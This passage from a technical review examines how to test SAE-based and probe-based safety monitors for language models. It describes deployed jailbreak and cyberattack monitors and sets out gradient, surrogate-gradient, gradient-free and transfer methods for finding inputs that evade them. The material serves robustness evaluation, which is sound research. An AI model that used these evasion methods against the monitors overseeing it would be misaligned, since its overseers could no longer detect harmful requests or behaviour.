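The SAE features cancel out, so their thresholds have no effect and the model only adds a fixed vector to every activation. Gradients therefore pass through as usual, and the SAE causes no reconstruction damage. On four models, this gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than a similar shift calculated without an SAE. The thirteen attacks tested were templates, rewritten requests and one adaptive method that needs no gradient, so nobody has yet tested the defence with a gradient attack. If a gradient attack failed, a jump at the SAE's thresholds couldn't be the cause.

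### Masked regularisation as a remedy

Li and colleagues call for SAEs with less fragile features. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train them. The method mainly targets feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might stay off for short words because a separate feature for short S-words fires. A monitor that relied on the general feature would then miss inputs that the feature's label suggests it covers.

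Training an SAE encourages absorption because concepts that often occur together can share one active feature, so fewer features need to be active. Narayanaswamy and colleagues disrupt these pairings by giving each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "..." before the language model processes the text. They then train the SAE as usual to reconstruct the resulting activations.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. An absorption score of 100 would mean no absorption. With 20 active features per token, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma. The benefit shrank with more active features, and on Gemma the score got slightly worse with 80 or 160. Replacing half the tokens reduced absorption further on Pythia but made the reconstructions less accurate.

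The method also improved the performance of probes on SAE features when they were tested on data unlike their training data. Across eight such datasets, average performance rose by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, though probes on raw activations still did better.

"Robustness" in these results means coping with unfamiliar text. Narayanaswamy and colleagues didn't test inputs designed to cause errors. Training on random replacements might make an SAE less sensitive to a single changed token, but an attacker searches many thousands of replacements for the most damaging one.

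The training objective is another reason for caution. It rewards the SAE for reconstructing the activation of the altered text, but has no term for keeping the features the same before and after the alteration. An SAE could therefore score perfectly while producing quite different features for two nearly identical sentences, which is the fault Li and colleagues found. The SAEs also keep their hard cut-off, a variant of BatchTopK, so a tester would face the same incomplete gradient as before. Repeating the synonym test on SAEs trained with and without masking would be an easy way to find out whether masking makes the features steadier.

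## Monitors in use and where their thresholds sit

A monitor can contain a hard threshold in three places. The SAE's activation function may switch features on and off. The builder may then turn feature strengths into yes-or-no values before a classifier reads them. Almost every monitor also compares its score with a cut-off to decide whether to raise an alarm. A tester with full access can get around all three thresholds, but they disrupt the gradient to very different degrees. The monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in January 2026 have only the alarm cut-off.

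### The threshold inside the SAE

A tester who can run the SAE's encoder can read the pre-activations, compute gradients from them, and check the resulting text on the real monitor. Deleting the threshold from the monitor wouldn't work, because the probe's weights are fitted to the thresholded values, and thousands of features that are normally zero would add to the score.

The builder can remove the jump properly by fitting a new probe to the pre-activations. Tillman and Mossing lost no accuracy when they did this, so a monitor that is easier to test may perform just as well.

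### Features as yes-or-no values

Some designs discard the strength of each feature and keep only whether it is on. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, add up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, then apply a cut-off of 1:

$$F_i = \sum_t f_{t,i}, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

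A logistic regression takes only the values $b_i$ as input. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and use JumpReLU, so the input passes through two jumps in a row. If a feature's JumpReLU threshold is above 1, the two jumps coincide, because a single active token is enough to make $b_i$ equal to 1.

Suppose a feature's strengths add up to 1.4 and its readout weight is 2, so it contributes 2 to the score. Lowering the sum to 1.1 changes nothing, and lowering it to 1.0 removes the whole contribution. The gradient is zero at every step. JumpReLU alone leaves a usable gradient for switching features off, but the second cut-off removes that gradient too. An ordinary gradient attack would stay at its starting point, which at least makes the problem easy to notice.

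A gradient-based test can handle the threshold by keeping the real comparison on the forward pass and giving it a slope of 1 on the backward pass, the same method that broke thermometer encoding. Passing the sums forward would be a mistake, because in a long text a feature might add up to 40, and the classifier would then receive a contribution of 80 instead of the usual 2.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) build a monitor entirely from yes-or-no values. They train an SAE on the first block of a small Llama model and select 134 features that respond to meaningful words in harmful prompts. Each feature counts as firing when its strength exceeds its own threshold, and a logical rule decides whether to block the prompt.

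Their best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of these features fire on the same token. It caught 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of 250 harmless ones. Blocking whenever any feature fired caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the harmless ones. Such rules are appealing because people can read them, but this also lets a tester look up how far each feature is from the relevant threshold.

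### The alarm and the decision to escalate

A tester with full access can ignore the final threshold, which turns a score into a verdict. Attacking the probe's score $s$ before the sigmoid converts it to a probability is safer, because the probability's gradient can vanish. At $s = 12$, the probability is close to 1 and its slope is only about 0.000006, while $s$ still responds normally to changes in the activation.

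This threshold takes more care when a monitor has two stages. In a cascade, a cheap probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system combines both stages:

$$z_{final} = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

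With made-up thresholds of −1 for sending a conversation to the second classifier and 0 for refusing it, a conversation with a probe score of −0.9 and a classifier score of 5 gets a combined score of about 1.76, so the system refuses it. A tester who follows the gradient of the combined score has to lower that score by about 1.76. But if the probe score falls by 0.1, the conversation never reaches the second classifier and the system lets it through. The combined score's gradient leaves out that jump, much as backpropagation leaves out the step in JumpReLU. The tester can account for this by attacking the two scores separately and counting a success on either route.

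Some cascades have many early exits. The probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) is a polynomial of the raw activation, computed one term at a time, stopping early when the answer is clear. The polynomial is smooth, so every jump in the monitor's output comes from a decision to stop or to raise an alarm.

### What deployed monitors contain

Three publications describe monitors built for real products in enough detail to locate their thresholds. The first is Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

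| | Goodfire | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's input | SAE features | Raw activations from all layers | Raw activations from one layer |
| Jump in an SAE | Top-k | None | None |
| Jump inside the probe | Random forest | None | None |
| Cut-off on the score | Choice of a label for each token | Escalation and refusal | Alarm, with optional escalation |
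| Published tests | Synthetic and real messages | Human attackers and saved jailbreaks | Existing and model-written jailbreaks |

Only Rakuten's monitor uses an SAE. It runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the company's main model and passes activations from layer 12 through an SAE with 32,768 features. A classifier then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs in a company's language-model safeguards.

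SAEs of this type usually switch to JumpReLU after training, but Goodfire keeps a top-k function that applies to the whole sequence, so features on different tokens compete for places. In principle, a sentence that strongly activates many features could push out a weaker feature on a phone number elsewhere in the passage. An attack on only the phone number's tokens would miss this weakness.

The classifier adds more jumps because it is a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of checks, such as whether a feature's strength is above 0.7. The forest's output stays constant until the result of some check changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yes-or-no features cause the same problem, but here the cut-offs are inside the classifier. A tester can replace the cut-offs with smooth approximations or search using only the forest's scores.

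Monitors without an SAE can also have this problem. Goodfire's comparison probe on raw activations was XGBoost, another classifier made of decision trees, so its gradient is no more useful.

Goodfire reports no adversarial test of its filter. This is understandable, because the filter is mainly meant to catch personal data that customers type in passing, and most customers have no reason to defeat it. But it is the only deployed monitor in this group that uses an SAE, and it has jumps in two places before its final decision. Without an adversarial test, we can't tell from Goodfire's report whether those jumps mislead a gradient attack.

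### Probes without a jump

Anthropic's probe is a weighted sum of activations from every layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues smooth this sum over recent tokens with a moving average, so that they can score a conversation while the model is still writing. Every operation before the escalation threshold has an ordinary gradient.

The Gemini probes are slightly more complicated. Kramár and colleagues pass each token's activation through a small ReLU network, giving a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. One of their designs then takes the largest value over all the tokens for each of several learned directions $v_h$:

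$$f(X) = \sum_h \max_j\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Keeping only the largest value resembles top-k, but the output changes continuously. If the two highest tokens score 3.0 and 2.9, lowering the first by 0.5 makes the second the new maximum, and the output falls only from 3.0 to 2.9. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, so here it overstates what the attacker can achieve. With JumpReLU, the gradient can predict a small fall when the actual fall is large. The probe that Kramár and colleagues prefer takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which is also continuous.

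In their published tests, both companies used attack prompts rather than following the probe's gradient. Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, a strategy that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a strategy that did this for all eight.

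Gradient masking can't have inflated that result, since people who type prompts don't use gradients. The result still depends on how hard they searched. An earlier cascade without the probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one is weak evidence that it is stronger. Paid participants had also found no universal jailbreak against the earlier cascade that answered every question in similar detail. Expert attackers outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks against it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

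Kramár and colleagues tested their preferred probe on two sets of attacks. The first set applied published jailbreaks to harmful requests, and the probe missed 2.41% of them. For the second set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The probe missed 42.46% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary text classifier, missed 8.74% of the first set and 20.65% of the second.

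They call the second set adaptive red teaming, but the rewriting model made only one attempt at each request. A tester who could use the probe's score to improve the prompt over many attempts might well do better. Monitors with no jump have also failed adaptive tests, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### System cards from 2026

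Several system cards from 2026, the reports AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and safeguards, mention monitors. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.6 card that it serves two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, with "activation classifiers" that can intervene in sensitive fields. That term could cover a probe on raw activations or one on SAE features. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour in all external use that involves tools. Such a monitor could read text, activations or both.

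In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among its practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes analysis of the model's internals, to help check how far to trust the alignment assessment. Separate classifiers block dangerous requests. The security company NeuralTrust describes the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 as a probe on internal activations followed by a language-model classifier. This matches the cascade in Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

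None of these descriptions identifies a deployed safety monitor that reads SAE features. A company could use one without disclosing it, so this is only weak evidence about how common such monitors are. Still, outsiders have no named example at a leading AI company whose robustness they could question on these grounds.

### Whether SAE features help detection

Accuracy may be one reason for their absence. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compares eight detection methods on six datasets in a benchmark named SAEGuardBench. It measures each method's AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing.

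| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Raw activations did better on all four models, and Rahman reports that wider SAEs, other layers and nonlinear classifiers didn't close the gap. The proposed explanation is that an SAE learns to reproduce the directions in which activations vary most. A direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones may vary little overall, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. In one analysis, such a direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% of the variance in what the reconstruction missed.

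The monitor on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.477, but losing information should push a monitor towards 0.5, not below it. The score could be noise around chance, or the probe could have learned a pattern that reversed on the test data. Rahman's project page, which reports these figures, doesn't specify how the monitor combines features across tokens, and that choice can change the result.

Tillman and Mossing found that, given enough training data, GPT-4o probes that used each SAE feature's highest value over the whole text detected harassment and violence better than probes that used the last token's raw activation. Taking the highest value improved the SAE probes but made raw-activation probes worse. With plenty of data, ten SAE features were enough for competitive results on harassment.

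However, when Tillman and Mossing trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages, the SAE probe generalised worse than the raw one. Adding a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and then probing the raw activation at the final token also improved accuracy. This takes more computation on each run because the model has to process the question. The method helped most when training examples were scarce, and adding SAE features improved accuracy only slightly more.

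Gallifant and colleagues' yes-or-no SAE features also outperformed both a count of words and a probe on the last token's raw activation, on tasks that included detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. The SAE features had the advantage of using every token, while the raw probe used only one. Tillman and Mossing's results suggest that simple pooling wouldn't necessarily have helped the raw probe, but learning which tokens to attend to might have.

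The jump doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy. Tillman and Mossing's probes did as well without it, and Gallifant and colleagues got good results from yes-or-no values alone. These results aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but a builder who wants SAE features seems to have a lot of freedom to choose a version with a better gradient.

Broader tests have been less encouraging for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features where they seemed most likely to help, with few training examples or unreliable labels, and they didn't seem to help even there.

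Goodfire found the opposite at Rakuten, where SAE probes kept more of their accuracy than raw-activation probes did when both were trained on invented messages and tested on real ones. The invented messages were used to protect customers' privacy. Goodfire suggests the result may differ from earlier work because the shift between training and real data was larger, many messages were in Japanese, labels applied to single tokens and the SAE had fewer features. A smaller language model that Goodfire had trained for the task still matched the SAE probe when predictions had to cover exactly the right words, and beat it when covering half of them was enough.

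*NExT-Guard* (2026) also reports good results for a safeguard that checks a model's output as it is generated, without needing token-level labels. It uses single SAE features in its analysis to detect violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning, with a threshold on each feature's activation. The selected features responded to the relevant words, while rival systems trained on token labels raised too many alarms.

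### A defence that changes the model

Assogba and colleagues (ICML 2026) also report a favourable result, though their jailbreak defence steers the model and doesn't detect anything. It shifts selected SAE features by a fixed amount, which bypasses their thresholds. They trained it on five kinds of jailbreak template and found that its advantage over steering without an SAE was especially clear on attacks it hadn't seen.

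That success may not come from features that detect jailbreaks. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeats the selection on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and examines the 25 features it produces. Of these, 21 respond to a token's position in the text, and shifting them accounts for most of the improvement on an unseen attack. Shifting the four that respond to content has little effect. A defence can evidently benefit from an SAE without using the interpretable concepts that make SAE monitors attractive.

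Rahman's proposed design, InterpGuard, keeps those concepts out of the detection step. A linear probe on raw activations flags prompts, with an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. An SAE then processes the flagged prompts to show a person which concepts were active. For 98% of harmful prompts, the ten strongest features included one related to safety. The SAE can still produce a misleading explanation, but its thresholds do not affect which prompts are flagged, and a gradient attack on the detector does not have to pass through them.

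## How to test a monitor that contains a jump

A linear probe on raw activations has a complete gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack is a reasonable first test. A developer who wants to use SAE features in the detection step needs several tests that fail for different reasons, and some evidence that those tests would find a weakness if the monitor had one.

### Fix the threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Someone attacking a monitor wants it to miss an input that should raise an alarm. The developer should set the alarm cut-off and its false-alarm rate before testing, because a lower cut-off makes any monitor harder to evade.

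The tester should know everything about the design. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random values generated anew for each input can qualify, but an SAE's weights don't, because replacing them means training another SAE.

Robustness can then be stated in two ways:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(x')\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x'\text{ evades}} D(x,x')\right]$$

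One measure of a monitor's robustness is its average loss on the worst input within a fixed budget, meaning a limit on how much the input can be changed. Another is the average size of the smallest change that makes the monitor fail. A monitor with thresholds can be steady at one budget and fail at twice that budget, so measuring the loss at a single budget can mislead.

A test of a text monitor needs two limits, one on changes to the activation and one on edits to the text. Most research on adversarial examples assumes that attackers can set the model's input numbers directly, and Carlini and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for language.

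### Test the score, then repair the gradient

The tester should attack the monitor's score before the sigmoid, not the probability or the alarm. Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, made the numbers entering the network's last step so large that the output probabilities were stuck near 0 and 1. Brendel and colleagues recount that gradient attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when they used those probabilities, but almost 100% of the time when they used the numbers before the last step.

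With JumpReLU, the score can be flat too. Suppose a toy monitor has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are also the pre-activations of two JumpReLU features with a threshold of 1. Its score is

$$s = 1.5 - 2f_1 + f_2$$

and it raises an alarm at 1 or above. At (0.8, 0.8) both features are off, the score is 1.5 and the exact gradient is (0, 0). The tester may change each input by up to 0.3. PGD doesn't move, although raising $x_1$ to 1.01 would lower the score to −0.52.

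The next test keeps the real function on the forward pass and uses a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. The adaptive bump from the work on spiking networks gives each feature a slope of about 0.32 at a distance of 0.2 from its threshold. The gradient becomes (−0.63, +0.32), so raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ should lower the score. One step of 0.25 in each reaches (1.05, 0.55), where the score is −0.60 and there is no alarm.

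If the monitor is a weighted sum of JumpReLU features, the tester can use the exact slope of the noise-averaged score instead of choosing a bump. Both methods require choosing a width, and a poor choice can hide the jump again. It is worth trying several widths, and then a test that needs no gradient.

### Gradient-free tests

Gradient-free tests need only the monitor's scores or its verdicts. The four main methods come from work on image classifiers. Uesato and colleagues adapted SPSA, which compares scores at pairs of nearby points. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method, natural evolution strategies (NES). The other two are Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack and the random search introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019).

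The table gives their costs on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Method | What the tester sees | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Scores | Up to about 1.6 million |
| NES | Scores | 11,550 (median) |
| NES, verdicts only | Verdicts | 2.7 million (median) |
| Boundary Attack | Verdicts | 1.2 million (average) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 (average), with a limit of 10,000 |

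These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differed. NES had to produce a particular wrong label, the Boundary Attack looked for the smallest possible change, and the Square Attack stopped at the first wrong label. The SPSA figure is an upper limit, and many runs stayed far below it.

**SPSA.** The tester draws $n$ vectors $v_i$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and computes

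$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s(x+\delta v_i) - s(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

They then take a step that lowers the score, project the result back into the budget and repeat. On the toy monitor with $\delta = 0.25$, there are only two distinct pairs to try:

| Pair of points | Scores | Estimate from this pair |
|---|---|---|
| (1.05, 1.05) and (0.55, 0.55) | 0.45 and 1.50 | (−2.1, −2.1) |
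| (1.05, 0.55) and (0.55, 1.05) | −0.60 and 2.55 | (−6.3, +6.3) |

Their average is (−4.2, +2.1). This has the same signs as the stand-in gradient, and the tester found it from four scores without computing any slope. But with $\delta = 0.1$, all four scores would be 1.5 and the estimate would be zero.

Choosing $\delta$ is harder in high dimensions. Changing each of an activation's 4,096 numbers by $\delta$, up or down at random, moves the activation a distance of $64\delta$, but a random direction is almost perpendicular to any one feature's encoder weights. If those weights have length 1, the feature's pre-activation typically moves by only about $\delta$. If the feature is 0.2 below its threshold, practically no pair would reach the threshold with $\delta = 0.01$, but about 370 of 8,192 pairs would with $\delta = 0.1$. The points used for the estimate can lie outside the budget, since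 only the final input has to stay within it. But points that far away also switch many other features, which adds noise.

The number of pairs also matters. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, using up to 300 steps. This table gives its accuracy under attack.

| Estimates per step | 256 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 29% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| NES | 30% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
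| Changing one coordinate at a time | 72% | 69% | 43% | 10% |

A tester who stopped at 256 would have measured 29% accuracy under attack for an undefended network. A weak gradient-free test can therefore make a monitor look more robust than it is, just as a weak gradient test can.

The full-size test takes little compute if the tester changes the activation directly. For an SAE monitor that reads twenty features, 1.6 million evaluations take about as much compute as running Llama-3.1-8B on 17 tokens.

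**Natural evolution strategies.** NES replaces the random signs with Gaussian noise $u_i$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[s(x+\sigma u_i) - s(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of the score smoothed over the noise, including the contribution from the jump. For the toy monitor with $\sigma = 0.2$, that gradient is about (−2.7, +1.4). Ilyas and colleagues pass the estimate to PGD, which uses only its signs.

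They also have a version for testers who see only verdicts, which adds noise to the input and uses the fraction of noisy copies that get the desired verdict as a substitute score. With noise of up to 0.3 on each toy input, one copy in six doesn't trigger the alarm at (0.8, 0.8) and one in three doesn't at (0.9, 0.8), so raising $x_1$ improves the score even though both points get the same verdict. The score is useless where every copy gets the same verdict.

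SPSA and both versions of NES fail on a plateau wider than the noise they add to the input. Randomness in the monitor also makes their estimates less reliable, so the tester should average the score over repeated runs at each point.

**The Boundary Attack.** Starting from an input that evades the monitor, each round has two moves:

1. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged.
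2. If the result still evades the monitor, take a small step towards the original and keep it if that evades too.

Brendel and colleagues tune the first step so that about half the attempts succeed, which suggests that the boundary is nearly straight at that scale. They shrink the second step as progress slows, and stop the search when that step's size approaches zero. On the toy monitor, a search that starts at (1.4, 0.3) should end just past (1, 0.8), 0.2 from the original.

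The Boundary Attack is unaffected by masked gradients. Against a defensively distilled digit network, a single-step gradient attack failed completely, while the Boundary Attack needed a median squared change of 0.0042, slightly more than the 0.0036 for an ordinary network. However, it needs a starting point and many evaluations. Ten runs on one image ended in two different places, so a single run may miss the smallest change. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of evaluations by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, so the search can choose it without locating the boundary exactly along either.

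**Random search.** The Square Attack proposes a random change $\delta$, projects the result into the budget and keeps it only if the score improves:

$$x_{new} = \Pi(\hat x + \delta), \qquad \hat x \leftarrow x_{new}\ \text{ if }\ s(x_{new}) < s(\hat x)$$

Square Attack randomly proposes changes to an image in the form of coloured squares, which shrink over time. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because image networks apply small square filters. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 evaluations on average, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels independently. Activations aren't laid out like images, so that efficiency won't carry over. Random search can also stall on a plateau, where no small change improves the score. A tester could instead change the activation along one feature's encoder weights at a time, in steps large enough to cross that feature's threshold.

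The Square Attack worked very well on a known case of gradient masking, a digit-recognition network trained to resist limited changes to each pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change when they attacked it. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy.

| Budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
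| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At the middle budget, three other gradient-free attacks left accuracy at 32.4%, 75.8% and 94.9%. The weakest of them tried only the corners of a small box inside the allowed region. No single method is reliably the strongest. On a different defence for CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 starts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, while the Square Attack reduced it only to 7.2%.

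### Transfer from a twin without the jump

The next test finds inputs that fool a plain ReLU copy of the monitor, then tries them on the real one. The copy should keep the trained encoder and probe weights. In the toy monitor, the ReLU version has gradient (−2, +1) at (0.8, 0.8). Moving each coordinate the full 0.3 against the sign of its gradient leads to (1.1, 0.5), where the real monitor's score is −0.7. The copy must not keep the threshold by using ReLU($z-1$), because its gradient at the starting point would then be zero, like the real monitor's.

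A successful transfer proves that the real monitor has a weakness, but transfer can fail even when a weakness exists. For example, adding a third JumpReLU feature with a pre-activation of 0.1 and a readout weight of −6 changes the ReLU copy's gradient to (−2, +1, −6). If the total distance moved is limited to 0.25, most of the movement goes to the third feature, which is far from its threshold. $x_1$ rises by only 0.08, no feature switches on, and the transfer fails. Raising $x_1$ alone by just over 0.2 would have evaded the monitor within the same limit.

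Transfer tests can miss weaknesses in real defences too. Uesato and colleagues tested a system that had won a public competition on adversarial defences, which used a trained network to clean images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% on images built against the undefended classifier, but 0% when they ran PGD through the cleaning network and classifier together. Because the whole system was smooth, an ordinary gradient test could find the weakness that the transfer test missed.

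Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks transfer well from a copy to its target when the copy is almost identical to the target and easier to attack, so the tester should modify the trained monitor instead of training a new one. If the monitor contains something with no obvious smooth version, such as a random forest, the next best option is to train a substitute on its outputs, like the imitation networks that Mahmood and colleagues used.

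### Raise the budget and report the worst case

The tester should repeat all these tests at larger budgets until nearly every input evades the monitor. A check from the 2018 re-tests is that the success rate should reach 100% when there is no limit on the change. At smaller budgets, the tester can check an SAE monitor more precisely by calculating how far the activation must move to switch each feature. In the three-feature monitor discussed earlier, feature C could switch on after a movement of 0.125. If the success curve for such a monitor only starts to rise at 0.4, where feature A switches off, the search has probably missed C.

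Each attack also needs several random starts and enough steps. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeated runs can often lower measured accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Plots of the loss against the number of steps help to show when an attack has finished and when one method overtakes another. For example, the adaptive surrogate of Wang, Zhao and colleagues overtook two other methods that had raised the loss faster at first.

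But a flat curve is convincing only if the loss levels off at a similar value under methods that don't rely on the same gradient. PGD's curve on the toy monitor is flat from the first step because PGD never moves the input.

The tester should count an input as a failure if any attack fooled the monitor on it. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 40 of 100 inputs and SPSA succeeds on 35, with 20 inputs in common. Reporting only the better attack gives 40 failures, but the two attacks together found 55.

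Comparing the methods input by input also helps to diagnose masking, because overall accuracies can look much the same whether or not SPSA often succeeds where PGD fails. Uesato and colleagues made this comparison for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on another network, with accuracies of 61.1% and 64.9% and nearly equal final losses on most images. The agreement in both cases is good evidence that the gradient was usable.

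### When the input is text

In text, the smallest possible change is a whole token. Each token has a vector of numbers, its embedding, that the model reads. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ a candidate's, the gradient gives the estimate

$$\text{change in score} \approx \nabla_e s\cdot(e'-e)$$

This estimate assumes the score changes linearly across a large gap, so it can only rank candidates. The tester then has to run the most promising ones through the real system.

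A one-number toy example shows the effect of a jump. The score is $1.5 - 2f$, where $f$ is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1. The current symbol has the value 0.8, and three replacements are allowed.

| Replacement's value | Estimate from the exact gradient | Estimate with the stand-in | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.19 | −2.2 |

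The exact gradient ranks all three equally. The stand-in's estimates are badly wrong in size, but they put the right candidate first.

A zero gradient stops a search over continuous inputs, but it turns a search over discrete inputs into random guessing, which can still succeed. For example, if one replacement in a thousand evades a monitor and the tester tries 250 at random, they have a 22% chance of finding one. An attack on text can therefore succeed fairly often even if its gradient contributes nothing. To check whether the gradient helps, the tester can run the same search with the candidates in random order and the same number of trials. If the success rate stays the same, the gradient wasn't helping.

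The gradient-free methods need changes to work on text too. SPSA and NES add small amounts to every input number, and the Boundary Attack takes ever smaller steps, but neither is possible with tokens. Random search is easier to adapt because it needs only a list of allowed edits and a way to compare scores. A tester can still use the other methods on the activation, but then has to check whether any allowed text produces an activation close to the one they found.

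A tester can find the true worst case for a few short inputs by trying every allowed one-token edit. Subtracting the worst case that the gradient attack found gives the exact value of what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, which is impossible to calculate exactly for images. The tester also has to confirm that the edited text should still trigger an alarm.

### A matched experiment

Testing one monitor thoroughly shows whether it has hidden weaknesses, but separating the effect of the jump from the effect of sparsity requires comparing monitors that differ in little else. A researcher could train ReLU, JumpReLU, gated and top-k SAEs on the same activations, with the same number of features and the same average number active per token. They would then fit the same kind of linear probe to each and set the cut-offs to give equal false-alarm rates. Reconstruction quality and ordinary detection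 accuracy can't both be matched as well, so the researcher should report them.

Each monitor then goes through two sets of tests on the same inputs and budgets. The first is PGD with the default gradient. The second uses the stand-in gradient, the gradient-free methods and transfer from a ReLU twin. Both sets should get the same total computing time, with the extra time for PGD going into more steps and random starts. Otherwise the second set might find more weaknesses just because it runs longer. The monitors are then compared by their masking gap, the share of inputs on which the second set succeeds and default PGD fails.

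The tests need a positive control, which is a monitor with known weaknesses. The simplest way to make one is to apply Goodfellow's staircase, with very fine steps, to the ReLU monitor's score. The second set of tests should succeed about as often on this control as on the unmodified ReLU monitor.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a more demanding control for image classifiers. It plants a fooling input for each image as follows:

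1. Sample some points close to the image and others at the edge of the budget.
2. Freeze the network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Skip the image if this is impossible.
3. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every sampled point at the edge is now a fooling input, so an adequate attack should find one.
4. Try about as many random points as the attack had evaluations. If random guessing also succeeds, the test was too easy to be informative.

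Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

This method works well for an SAE monitor with a linear probe, because the researcher can train a new probe while keeping the SAE frozen. At least some of the planted inputs should require switching a feature on. If switching features off were enough, a test using JumpReLU's default gradient could pass the control without encountering the flat region below the threshold.

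Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted version of the control for systems that pair a classifier with a detector. In the usual control, the attack must find an input that fools the classifier without setting off the detector. In the inverted one, the input must fool the classifier and also set off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one of these controls but is unlikely to pass both.

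The possible results of the matched experiment would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The second set of tests misses the known weaknesses | The tests are too weak to support any conclusion below |
| The masking gap is near zero for all four SAEs | The default gradient gave a fair test at these budgets |
| The gap is similar for all four and clearly above zero | Sparsity hides weaknesses, and the jump adds little |
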